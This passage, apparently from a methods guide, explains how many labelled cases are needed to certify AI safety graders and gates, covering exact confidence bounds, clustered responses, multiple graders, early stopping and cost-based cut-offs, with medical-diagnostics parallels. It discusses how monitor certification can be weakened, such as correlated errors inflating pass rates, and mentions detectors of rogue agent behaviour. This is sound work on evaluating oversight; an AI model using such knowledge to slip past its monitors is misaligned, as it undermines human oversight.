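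### Perfect scores

If a grader flags each harmful case with probability $Se$, independently of the others, it flags all $n$ of them with probability $Se^n$. The evaluator wants a grader that only just reaches the required sensitivity, $Se_0$, to get a perfect score at most 5% of the time, so $Se_0^{\,n} \le 0.05$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\ln(Se_0)$ is negative, gives the zero-miss rule:

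$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(Se_0)}$$

For a required sensitivity of 90%, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the test needs 29 harmful cases. It needs 59 for 95%, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. Because $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3, the number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the tolerated miss rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons for bounding the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. After $n$ operations without the complication, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$.

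Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI systems themselves, counting harmful outputs instead of missed cases. The largest of the eight test suites reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand. A system with exactly that failure rate would produce no failures on a popular 520-prompt suite 59% of the time.

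### Allowing one or two misses

A test that permits no misses is cheap but harsh. To allow some, the evaluator uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact version of the lower confidence bound introduced earlier. If the grader misses $k$ of $n$ harmful cases, the bound is the sensitivity $Se_L$ at which $k$ or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} (1-Se_L)^i \, Se_L^{\,n-i} = 0.05$$

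With $k = 0$ this reduces to $Se_L^{\,n} = 0.05$, the zero-miss rule again. The smallest test sets that satisfy it are:

| Required sensitivity | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Permitting one miss requires nearly 60% more cases than permitting none. The evaluator has to choose the column before testing, because moving to the next column after a miss changes the error rate, as discussed below under early stopping.

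Comparing the observed share with the requirement, without calculating a lower bound, is a much weaker test. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) required in advance that its judge model agree with hand-checked labels at least 90% of the time. In the group of citations with the best-validated result, the judge was right in 43 of 45 cases, or 95.6%, with a two-sided 95% interval from 85.2% to 98.8%. The observed share is above 90%, but the lower bound is below it. With two errors, an evaluator would have needed 61 cases to show at least 90% agreement.

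### The chance of refusing a good grader

All these numbers control only the risk of false certification. Suppose the requirement is 95% sensitivity and a grader's true sensitivity is 97%. The grader meets the requirement, but its probability of flagging all 59 harmful cases is $0.97^{59}$, or about 17%. A grader with a true sensitivity of 99% passes only 55% of the time, and a grader needs 99.6% to pass four times out of five. The 124-case test, which permits two misses, raises the 97% grader's chance of passing to only 28%.

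The test's power is the probability that a good enough grader passes. To plan for it, the evaluator has to assume a true sensitivity as well as set a required one. For example, the required sensitivity might be 90%, the assumed true sensitivity 95% and the minimum power 80%. For each permitted number of misses, the evaluator finds the smallest test set that keeps the probability of false certification at or below 5%, then calculates how often the 95% grader would pass. With 167 harmful cases and up to 10 misses, it would pass 78.4% of the time, just below the target. With 179 cases and up to 11 misses, it would pass 81.3% of the time, and a grader with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would pass 4.9% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs 179 harmful cases, about six times the 29 required under the zero-miss rule.

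A few more cases would lower the 95% grader's chance of passing. At 190 cases the test still permits only 11 misses, so the grader has more chances to exceed the limit and passes 76% of the time. At 191 the test permits a twelfth miss. Calculating the exact sample size is therefore better than rounding up to a convenient number.

What drives the cost is the distance between the true value and the requirement:

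| Required sensitivity | True sensitivity | Harmful cases | Misses permitted | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 76 | 3 | 81% |
| 90% | 95% | 179 | 11 | 81% |
| 95% | 99% | 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 95% | 98% | 234 | 6 | 81% |

If the required accuracy is 95% and the grader's true accuracy is 97%, the usual normal approximation gives about 630 labelled cases. A developer whose grader is barely above the requirement may find it easier to improve the grader than to prove that it passes.

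The assumed true value is a guess, and people tend to guess too high. *Unblinded sample size re-estimation for diagnostic accuracy studies* (Zapf and Hoyer, 2020) cites a medical study whose planners expected a sensitivity of 91% and found 75.8%. No sample size would have given that test a good chance of meeting a 90% requirement, but smaller overestimates matter too. If an evaluator collects 76 cases on the assumption that the grader catches 97% of harm, but it catches 95%, the grader's chance of passing drops from 81% to 47%.

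### Specificity

The calculation for specificity is the same, with safe cases in place of harmful ones and false alarms in place of misses. To show a specificity of at least 99%, an evaluator needs 299 safe cases with no false alarms, or 473 with one. If the true specificity is 99.5%, the evaluator needs roughly 2,000 safe cases to have an 80% chance of showing that it is at least 99%.

A random sample of real traffic provides the necessary safe cases with almost no extra effort, since nearly all traffic is safe. A test set with added harmful cases may contain too few safe ones. For example, a balanced set of 179 harmful and 179 safe cases could not show a specificity above 98.3%, even if the grader raised no false alarms.

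The grader has to pass on both sensitivity and specificity. If each test has a power of 80%, a good grader passes both only 64% of the time. An overall power of 80% requires about 89% on each, which in the example of 90% against 95% means roughly 235 cases of each kind instead of 179. Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, calculate power for the two measures together, so that extra power on one can offset a shortfall on the other and the study isn't larger than it has to be. When cases are sampled at random and harm is rare, the specificity test will usually have plenty of power, so the sample size depends on sensitivity.

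### From harmful cases to total labels

When an evaluator draws cases at random, the number of labels needed is the number of harmful cases required divided by the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, finding 59 harmful cases takes about 5,900 labels, and finding 179 takes about 17,900. At two minutes a label, 5,900 labels take nearly 200 hours. At a base rate of 0.1%, both label counts are ten times higher, and random sampling stops being practical for most organisations. The enrichment and verdict-based sampling described in the previous section address this problem.

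Medical studies of diagnostic accuracy also need large samples when the condition is rare. *A diagnostic phase III/IV seamless design to investigate the diagnostic accuracy* describes a study of bleeding after thyroid surgery, a complication in about 1.5% of patients. The study needed 22 patients with the complication to test for a minimum sensitivity of 80%, and therefore 1,470 patients in total.

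Those figures are averages, so a random sample of 5,900 outputs will contain fewer than 59 harmful ones nearly half the time. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure of reaching 59 should plan to sample about 7,200. Sampling until the 59th harmful case is found is safer still, because the stopping point then depends on the reference labels and not on the grader's verdicts.

Medical researchers often use a formula by the statistician Nancy Buderer, which builds in the base rate $p$. With an anticipated sensitivity $Se$ and a margin of error $L$ on either side,

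$$N = \frac{1.96^2 \, Se\,(1-Se)}{L^2 \, p}$$

The formula for specificity replaces $Se$ with $Sp$ and $p$ with $1-p$, and the study needs the larger of the two sample sizes. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give an example in which a sensitivity of 80%, a margin of 3 points and a prevalence of 20% require 3,415 people. The sample sizes for sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports sample sizes of 1,383 for sensitivity and 82 for specificity, with an average prevalence of 10% and a margin of 5 points on each measure.

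Buderer's formula gives the number of cases needed to estimate sensitivity to within a chosen margin, whereas certification tests whether sensitivity meets a required minimum. Malhotra and Indrayan warn that the formula ignores the risk of a false negative conclusion and so doesn't suit hypothesis tests. Suppose an evaluator expects a sensitivity of 95% and chooses a margin of 5 points, reasoning that the lower end of the interval will then fall at the required 90%. The formula gives 73 harmful cases, or about 7,300 labels at a base rate of 1%. With 73 cases, the exact test permits two misses, and a grader whose true sensitivity is 95% would pass only 29% of the time.

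### Responses that resemble each other

The binomial calculation assumes that cases are independent, but in test sets they rarely are. Evaluators collect several responses to each prompt, or write prompts as variations on a few templates, and a grader that misses one response will probably miss others from the same prompt or template.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each prompt contributes $m$ responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's errors on responses to the same prompt, then

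$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If a test set has 59 prompts with ten responses each, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.3, the denominator is 3.7 and the 590 labels carry about as much information as 160 independent ones. The 0.3 is only illustrative, and an evaluator should estimate the correlation from the data. Even with a correlation of 0.1, clusters of 25 reduce a test set's effective size to 29% of its nominal size, according to Kaur's figures.

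Correlated errors make a zero-miss test much easier to pass. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 95% faces 60 harmful responses, ten from each of six prompts. If its errors are independent, it gets a perfect score 5% of the time. If its miss rate varies between prompts, giving errors on the same prompt a correlation of 0.3 (in a beta-binomial model), it gets a perfect score 27% of the time. The misses are then concentrated in some prompts, and a sample of only six prompts may include none of them.

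Putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula is not a sound way to correct for this. Kaur points out that the formula applies to a whole number of independent trials, while the effective size is an approximation based on variances. The two methods can give quite different results. For a zero-miss test of 95%, multiplying 59 by 3.7 gives 218 harmful responses, whereas the beta-binomial model requires 140, ten from each of 14 prompts. Kaur recommends reporting both the exact bound on the nominal counts and a bound from a model of the clustering. Where prompts are easy to obtain, the simplest option is to take one harmful response from each of 59 unrelated prompts, which also requires the fewest labels.

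Evaluators also have to make clear what they are counting. In Kaur's example, the published documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document doesn't give the number of harmful ones. A reader can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses. Similarly, a red-teamer's hundred attempts at refining one attack are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

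### Several hazards or several graders

A certificate may cover ten categories of harm, such as self-harm, fraud and weapons, and require the grader to pass in every one. As with the two accuracy measures, this requirement needs no correction against false certification, because a grader that falls short in one category must still pass that category's test to be certified. This is called an intersection–union test, and *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* (Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf, 2025) uses it for sensitivity and specificity together. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, drug trials that must succeed on two endpoints also need no adjustment, but they are more likely to miss a real benefit.

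The chance of failing at least one category grows quickly with the number of categories. A grader with a true sensitivity of 99% in all ten categories passes a single 59-case zero-miss test 55% of the time, but passes all ten only about once in 380 attempts. A grader with a true sensitivity of 95%, tested against a requirement of 90% with 179 cases per category, passes all ten 13% of the time. Restoring overall power to 80% requires a power of almost 98% in each category, which takes around 350 harmful cases per category, or 3,500 altogether. If each category makes up 0.1% of traffic, finding those cases by random sampling would take around 350,000 labels.

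Pooling the categories reduces the number of labelled cases needed, but it can hide poor performance in one category. A grader that catches 99% of harm in nine categories and half of it in the tenth has an average sensitivity of 94%, if the categories are equally common, and could pass a pooled requirement of 90%. A reasonable compromise might be to require a high sensitivity overall and a lower minimum in each category. Under any rule, readers need the counts for each category. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports them by domain, with confidence intervals, for its automated evaluator, which is good practice. The evaluator's reported error rates are probably somewhat too low, though, because reviewers re-examined only the 84 responses where evaluator and human had disagreed, and removed 18 of the errors. As the previous section explained, that procedure can remove errors but cannot add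 any.

Issuing a separate verdict for each category increases the chance that at least one will be wrong. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, checked the labels of 29 groups of data against verdicts from Claude Fable 5. The target was 95% confidence, for all the groups jointly, that at most 5% of the labels in each were wrong. The study used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests, so the permitted chance of wrongly passing any one group fell from 5% to 0.17%. One group failed with five wrong labels in 299, an observed rate of 1.7%, but would have passed with four.

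Choosing the best of several graders needs a correction for the same reason. Suppose a developer tests 20 graders on the same 59 harmful cases, and each has a sensitivity of exactly 95% and makes errors independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 63%. Real graders share many errors, which lowers that chance, but nobody knows in advance by how much. With the Bonferroni correction, the zero-miss test needs 117 harmful cases instead of 59, which seems a modest increase for testing 20 graders.

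Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, tested 20 candidate prompts for a gate that blocks attacks. They allowed a 10% chance of a false certificate overall, so 0.5% per prompt, and used exact bounds. Their smallest prompt-injection test had 149 attacks. To be certified at a miss rate of at most 10%, a prompt could miss no more than five of them (3.4%), whereas a single prompt chosen in advance could have missed nine. Of 12 combinations of model, dataset and permitted miss rate, four ended with no certified prompt. Two of those four used a dataset with 903 attacks, where the cause was probably a lack of good enough candidates rather than a small sample. A second method, which wrote new prompts in response to limited feedback from the certification set, produced a certified prompt in all 12.

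Tests are easy to undercount. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on clinical predictions, simulated 100 candidates whose harm rate was slightly above the limit and counted five tests for each. Correcting for all 500 tests kept the rate of false claims at or below 0.25%. Correcting for only 100 would raise the guaranteed ceiling on that rate from 5% to 25%. A developer who adjusts a grader's prompt after a failed test and runs the same test again has also added a candidate. The cleanest solution is to choose the grader on separate development cases, then test only that grader, once, on cases that nobody has used before.

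### Stopping early

Labels arrive one at a time, and an evaluator will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Stopping early to refuse a grader is harmless. If the plan allows up to 11 misses in 179 cases, the evaluator can stop at the twelfth miss. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% reaches that point after about 60 cases on average. Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues allow an early stop for disappointing results and leave the final test unadjusted, because such a stop cannot lead to certification.

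Repeating a test as cases are added, and stopping once the grader passes, raises the chance of certifying an inadequate grader. Suppose the requirement is 95% and an evaluator tests 59 cases, allowing no misses. If the grader fails, the evaluator extends the set to 93 cases, allowing one miss, and then if necessary to 124, allowing two. Each test taken alone has an error rate below 5%, but a grader at exactly 95% passes at least one of the three 9.3% of the time. With unlimited extensions, it would be certain to pass eventually. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the effect in rankings of language models. With six equally good models and 200 checks of the data, ordinary methods reported a false difference in 30% to 51% of runs, against a nominal 5%. *Telling FIBS* describes labelling rows until its claim held at the stated confidence. If the study repeated the test as rows were labelled,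 its real error rate was higher than the correction for 29 groups suggests.

The solution is a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. In a simple version, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and chooses in advance a plausible sensitivity for the grader, say 99% when the requirement is 95%. Each harmful case that the grader flags multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each miss multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the grader's true sensitivity is 95% or less, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator may therefore certify the grader as soon as the score reaches 20. Statisticians call such a score an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same rule to evaluate language models with fewer labels, stopping when the score reaches one divided by the permitted error.

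With these numbers, the score reaches 20 after 73 cases with no misses, 113 with one or 153 with two. The fixed tests need 59, 93 and 124 cases, so being able to check the results at any time requires about a quarter more cases. But the test tends to end sooner for better graders. For a requirement of 90% and a bet on 95%, a grader with a true sensitivity of 95% needs about 180 harmful cases on average, and one with a true sensitivity of 99% needs about 65. The figure of 180 is close to that of the fixed design, but here the grader always passes if testing continues long enough. Some runs will be far longer than average, so the evaluator should also set a maximum number of cases.

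Some valid sequential methods need more cases than this. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose bound in which the margin after $n$ cases is $\sqrt{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error. At $\delta = 0.05$, the margin doesn't fall to 5 percentage points until about 1,220 cases, so even a flawless grader would need that many to show a sensitivity of 95%. The formula doesn't account for how little a proportion close to 100% varies. When requirements are demanding, the choice of method can matter more than the decision to stop early.

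Another approach is to stop testing once an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. Across nine trial settings, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and barely changed the scores. Those evaluations ran about 200 items ten times each, whereas a grader's test set is short of distinct harmful cases, so savings that large seem unlikely here. The stopping rule is also designed for precision and does not cap the risk of false certification. Its safeguard for rare events takes effect only when measured performance falls below 1%. If correct verdicts are scored as successes, the safeguard would not apply to a grader that is right 99.5% of the time, so evaluators should score misses instead.

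### Practitioners' rules of thumb

Most people who build graders don't do these calculations, and published medical studies often omit them too. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey of 40 diagnostic studies in leading eye journals, of which only one reported calculating its sample size beforehand.

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) give a popular rule of labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. They put 10% to 20% of these into the grader's prompt, use 40% to 45% to refine it and keep the remaining 40% to 45% for a single final test, with 30 to 50 failures in it where possible. Only those failures count towards the estimate of sensitivity. The table shows what a given number of harmful test cases can establish about whether a grader meets a 90% sensitivity requirement.

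| Harmful test cases | Lower bound after a perfect score | Misses permitted | Chance that a grader with 95% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 81.9% | Cannot pass | 0% |
| 30 | 90.5% | 0 | 21% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 1 | 28% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 98.5% | 12 | 80% |

So the rule yields just enough cases to certify a sensitivity of 90%, though a good grader will usually fail the test, and too few to certify 95%. If the 100 to 200 examples were all harmful and all reserved for the test, the upper end of that range would be about right. The rule works better for lower requirements. With 50 harmful cases and a required sensitivity of 80%, the test permits five misses, and a grader with a true sensitivity of 95% passes 96% of the time. Husain and Shankar write for developers who want to find and fix faults in a product rather than certify a grader, and for that purpose 50 cases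 will expose a grader that misses a third of the harm.

The software accompanying Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics on fewer than 15 human labels. As the table shows, a perfect score on 15 harmful cases supports a sensitivity of about 82%, and a perfect score on a mix of 15 harmful and harmless cases supports less. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. A bootstrap redraws cases at random from the test set to see how much the result varies. If the grader missed nothing, every redrawn set also contains no misses, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% whether the test had 15 cases or 1,500.

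Another common figure is that 100 cases give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) relies on it to separate judges with error rates of 53% and 99%, and it is ample for a gap that large. The margin is widest for proportions near 50% and shrinks towards either end, so the ten-point figure is little help in judging whether a grader catches 90% or 95% of harmful cases. That measurement would also need 100 harmful cases, and a random sample of 100 outputs at a base rate of 1% contains, on average, one.

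## Setting the required accuracy from base rates and error costs

Every sample size so far was based on a required accuracy, such as 90% or 95%. For a gate, the right figure depends on how often the system produces harmful outputs, how much damage a missed one does, and how much people lose when the gate withholds a harmless one. Researchers who evaluate medical tests combine these three factors in one formula, which applies to graders with almost no changes.

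### The expected cost of a gate

Let $c_m$ be the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm, each compared with the right verdict. With base rate $p$, the average cost per output is

$$C = p\,(1-Se)\,c_m + (1-p)(1-Sp)\,c_f$$

Only the ratio of the two costs affects which grader is better, so we can set the cost of a false alarm to 1 and the cost of a miss to $R$.

Grader A has 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and grader B has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. They could be two products, or one product with two settings. For every 10,000 outputs, they perform like this:

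| Base rate | Grader | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A | 1 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | B | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | A | 10 | 900 | 52% |
| 10% | B | 100 | 90 | 91% |

At a base rate of 1%, choosing A over B prevents nine misses and adds 891 false alarms, which is 99 for each miss prevented. A is therefore cheaper only if a miss costs more than 99 false alarms. At a base rate of 10%, A prevents 90 misses and adds 810 false alarms, so the break-even ratio falls to 9. In general, the more sensitive grader is cheaper when

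$$R > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{Sp_B - Sp_A}{Se_A - Se_B}$$

If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, A is still much the better gate at the lower base rate, even though ten out of eleven of its flags are wrong.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a flag. If a reviewer checks each flagged output and releases the harmless ones after two minutes, a false alarm takes two minutes of work and causes a short delay. A is then the better choice if a miss is worse than losing about three hours and twenty minutes of a reviewer's time, though A would send that reviewer 1,089 of every 10,000 outputs. If the gate blocks flagged outputs without review, a false alarm can itself be dangerous, for example when someone asking about a medicine gets no answer.

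### When a gate is worth having

Two policies need no grader at all. Passing everything costs $pR$ per output, and blocking everything costs $1-p$. A grader beats passing everything if

$$R > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{1-Sp}{Se}$$

and beats blocking everything if

$$R < \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{Sp}{1-Se}$$

These conditions and the break-even ratio divide the possible values of $R$ into four ranges. The table gives the cheapest policy for each range.

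| Base rate | Pass everything | Grader B | Grader A | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | below 11 | 11 to 999 | 999 to 89,910 | above 89,910 |
| 1% | below 1.1 | 1.1 to 99 | 99 to 8,910 | above 8,910 |
| 10% | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 9 | 9 to 810 | above 810 |

A bad grader may be worth using only within a narrow range of cost ratios. *StepShield* (2026) compared detectors of rogue behaviour by AI agents on a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue. A pattern-matching detector caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alerts were right. By the formulas above, it beats both passing everything and blocking everything only if a miss is between 10 and 18 times as costly as a false alarm. A language model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so it beats both policies at any ratio from 0.7 to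 233. Because it is more accurate on both rogue and harmless cases, it is better than the pattern matcher at every cost ratio.

### Why a single figure cannot state the requirement

Overall accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is the same as setting $R$ to 1. At a base rate of 1%, a grader that flags nothing therefore scores 99%, higher than both B (98.9%) and A (90.1%). On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and safe cases, A and B are both 94.5% accurate, so they would both pass a 94% requirement and both fail a 95% one, regardless of $R$.

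Measures of agreement have the same defect. At a base rate of 1%, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance, is 0.15 for A and 0.62 for B. A rule requiring a kappa of at least 0.6 would accept B and reject A. Yet if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, A's expected loss is a fifth of B's, and B does slightly worse than blocking everything.

The F1 score, an average of sensitivity and the share of flags that are right, is no better. A leads by 94.7% to 94.2% on a balanced test set, but B leads by 62% to 17% at a base rate of 1%. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of cases, even before anyone specifies the costs of errors. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one such filter, found its best F1 score, 0.971, at a cut-off of 0.60, but warns that this cut-off may not give the fewest harmful answers for an acceptable rate of refusing legitimate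 requests.

A minimum for sensitivity alone doesn't work either. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) call such a requirement usually pointless for a test that produces a score, because the tester can lower the cut-off until enough cases count as positive. A grader that blocks everything has 100% sensitivity. They also show that a low value on one measure can be acceptable, since a first-stage medical test with 99.9% sensitivity and 30% specificity could spare 30% of healthy patients further testing while missing one in a thousand sick patients. A requirement for a gate therefore has to cover both sensitivity and specificity. Jawad and colleagues, whose work on certified prompts was discussed earlier, treat the two separately, with the miss rate as the risk and the share of harmless inputs passed as the utility.

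### The acceptable region

Each grader is a point on a graph of sensitivity against specificity. For a given base rate and cost ratio, all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line. The operator's limit on the average cost determines which line separates acceptable graders from unacceptable ones, and the acceptable graders are on the side with higher sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the base rate is 1%, a miss costs 300 false alarms, and the operator will accept an average cost of at most 0.15 false alarms per output. The requirement is then

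$$3\,(1-Se) + 0.99\,(1-Sp) \le 0.15$$

A grader with perfect specificity needs a sensitivity of at least 95%, and one with perfect sensitivity needs a specificity of at least 84.8%. Between these two extremes, one percentage point of sensitivity offsets about three points of specificity. Grader A is acceptable, with a cost of 0.129, but Grader B is not, with a cost of 0.31.

Regulators and medical researchers more often set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, which mark out a rectangle on the graph. Korevaar and colleagues recommend this form, and the hypothesis test described earlier uses it. But no rectangle matches the line. Minimums of 97% sensitivity and 94% specificity keep the error cost within the operator's limit but exclude grader A, whose error cost is below the limit. Minimums of 95% and 85% include A, but they also allow a grader that just meets both and has an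 error cost of twice the limit.

The rectangle is easier to test, since each measure needs only its own lower confidence bound. To test against the line, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the cost. A simple, cautious method is to calculate 97.5% upper bounds on the miss rate and the false alarm rate, then put both into the cost formula. For most certificates the rectangle is probably good enough, provided its corner lies on the line and the certifier knows that the rectangle will exclude some acceptable graders.

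The required accuracy varies greatly between settings, as Cruz and Korthauer (2025) found in *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* for a blood test that detects many kinds of cancer. British guidelines refer patients for investigation if their risk of cancer is at least 3%, which implies that a missed cancer is as bad as 32.3 unnecessary referrals. Among patients with suspected lung cancer, about 30% have the disease, so even a test with no false alarms would need a sensitivity above 92.8% to improve on referring everybody. Among patients with suspected gynaecological cancer, only 3.7% have it, and a highly specific test with a sensitivity of about 30% could help. The actual test caught 49.1% of these cancers, its lowest sensitivity in any group, and still had a high probability of being useful.

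A chatbot's traffic can vary just as much. Questions about overdoses may produce far more harmful answers than questions about homework, so a gate that is good enough for homework questions may be worse than refusing every question about overdoses. If an operator can tell such topics apart, setting an accuracy requirement for each seems better than setting one based on their average.

Another approach sets the required accuracy by how often a flag must be correct. Korevaar and colleagues describe a method by the statistician Margaret Pepe and co-workers, which sets the minimum probability of disease that would justify acting on a positive result. The acceptable combinations of sensitivity and specificity then form a triangle, which includes tests with very low sensitivity. For a grader used as a gate, meeting this minimum is equivalent to doing better than passing every output. A grader that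 catches one harmful output in a hundred and never raises a false alarm meets it, but few people would consider that grader a safety measure, so the method also needs a minimum sensitivity.

An operator may also limit how many outputs can be flagged. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a rule for diagnosing strep throat, which affects about 35 in 100 children with a sore throat. The rule's evaluators wanted a sensitivity of 85% and antibiotics for no more than 40 children in 100. At that sensitivity, about 30 of the 35 infected children would get antibiotics. That leaves ten prescriptions for the 65 uninfected children, so the specificity had to be at least 85%. By the same reasoning, a gate with 99% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99% if the base rate is 1% and it may flag no more than 2% of all outputs.

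### Choosing the cut-off

Many graders give each output a score, and the operator flags everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so changing it can turn grader A into grader B.

If the score were a reliable probability of harm, the costs would determine the cut-off directly. Passing an output that is harmful with probability $q$ costs $qR$ on average, and blocking it costs $1-q$. Blocking is cheaper when

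$$q > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.01. The common default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of safety tests in South-East Asian languages, found that two widely used safety classifiers had their best F1 scores at a cut-off near 0.1.

In practice the scores are seldom reliable probabilities. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a safety classifier to Taiwan, uses the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its verdict as its score. A score of 0.1 does not mean that one in ten outputs with that score is harmful. The operator therefore has to choose the cut-off from labelled examples. They measure the share of harmful cases missed and the share of safe cases flagged at each candidate cut-off, calculate the expected cost using the base rate in real traffic, and choose the cut-off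 that minimises it. The base rate of the labelled set doesn't matter, so the operator can add as many harmful cases to it as necessary.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind set cut-offs for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each cut-off on a validation set by minimising a weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates, with the most weight on false positives. The right weights depend on how rare attacks are as well as how bad each error is, so this choice doesn't imply that they consider a false alarm worse than a missed attack. In the cost formula, the weight on the false positive rate is $1-p$ and the weight on the miss rate is $pR$, where $p$ is the fraction of requests that are attacks and $R$ is how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If one request in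 10,000 is an attack, the false positive rate deserves more weight unless a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

Some popular rules for choosing a cut-off contain an implicit cost ratio. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two cut-offs for classifiers of toxic text, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. The first cut-off maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Maximising this index minimises expected cost only if $R = (1-p)/p$, so it implicitly treats a miss as being as costly as 99 false alarms at a base rate of 1%, and 9 at 10%. Graders A and B have the same index. Korevaar and colleagues object that Youden's index often selects a cut-off at which sensitivity and specificity are both too low to be useful to doctors.

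The second cut-off in *Beyond Red-Teaming* is the lowest score among the 100 known harmful records, so the classifier's measured sensitivity on those records is 100% by construction. For new harmful outputs of the same kind, the zero-miss rule gives a lower bound of 97% on sensitivity. Choosing the cut-off this way does not limit false alarms, and a single harmless record mislabelled as harmful could lower it.

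Each possible cut-off defines a different candidate grader, so the operator has to choose one before the certification test, using different cases. Kramár and colleagues use separate prompts for training, choosing cut-offs and testing. They also draw the test cases from different kinds of traffic, including long documents and known attacks, so the test is harder than a fresh sample of the validation data would be.

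The cases used to choose the cut-off should include difficult ones. In the study of Jev, prompts from a benchmark of blatant requests scored so high that hardly any got through at a wide range of cut-offs. For harmful prompts from a subtler benchmark, the number that got through depended much more on the cut-off. An operator who looked only at the blatant requests could raise the cut-off a long way to reduce false alarms and see almost no extra misses.

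A gate can also have two cut-offs and send outputs that score between them to a slower, better judge. Kramár and colleagues paired a cheap classifier with a large language model in this way. When the language model judged the uncertain 8% of cases, the pair had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Costs can set both cut-offs. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and an always-correct second judge costs a fifth as much as a false alarm to consult, then it is worth consulting when the probability that an output is harmful is between 0.2% and 80%. The range would be narrower if the second judge could be wrong.

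### When nobody knows the costs

One objection to setting the required accuracy this way is that it depends on a number nobody has. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea of weighing a test's hits against its false alarms to a formula by the philosopher Charles Peirce, but states that the profit from hits and the loss from false alarms are usually unknown and impossible to measure.

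In 2006 the researchers Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way around this, called decision curve analysis. They calculated the value of a test for a whole range of cost ratios and looked at where the best choice changed. Their measure is net benefit, the number of harmful cases caught minus the false alarms, after converting false alarms into the same unit:

$$NB = Se\,p - (1-Sp)(1-p)\,\frac{1}{R}$$

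Net benefit equals $p - C/R$, where $C$ is the expected cost measured in false alarms, so the policy with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, write the last factor in the net benefit formula as the odds at a threshold probability, which is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would intervene. A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who uses it treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

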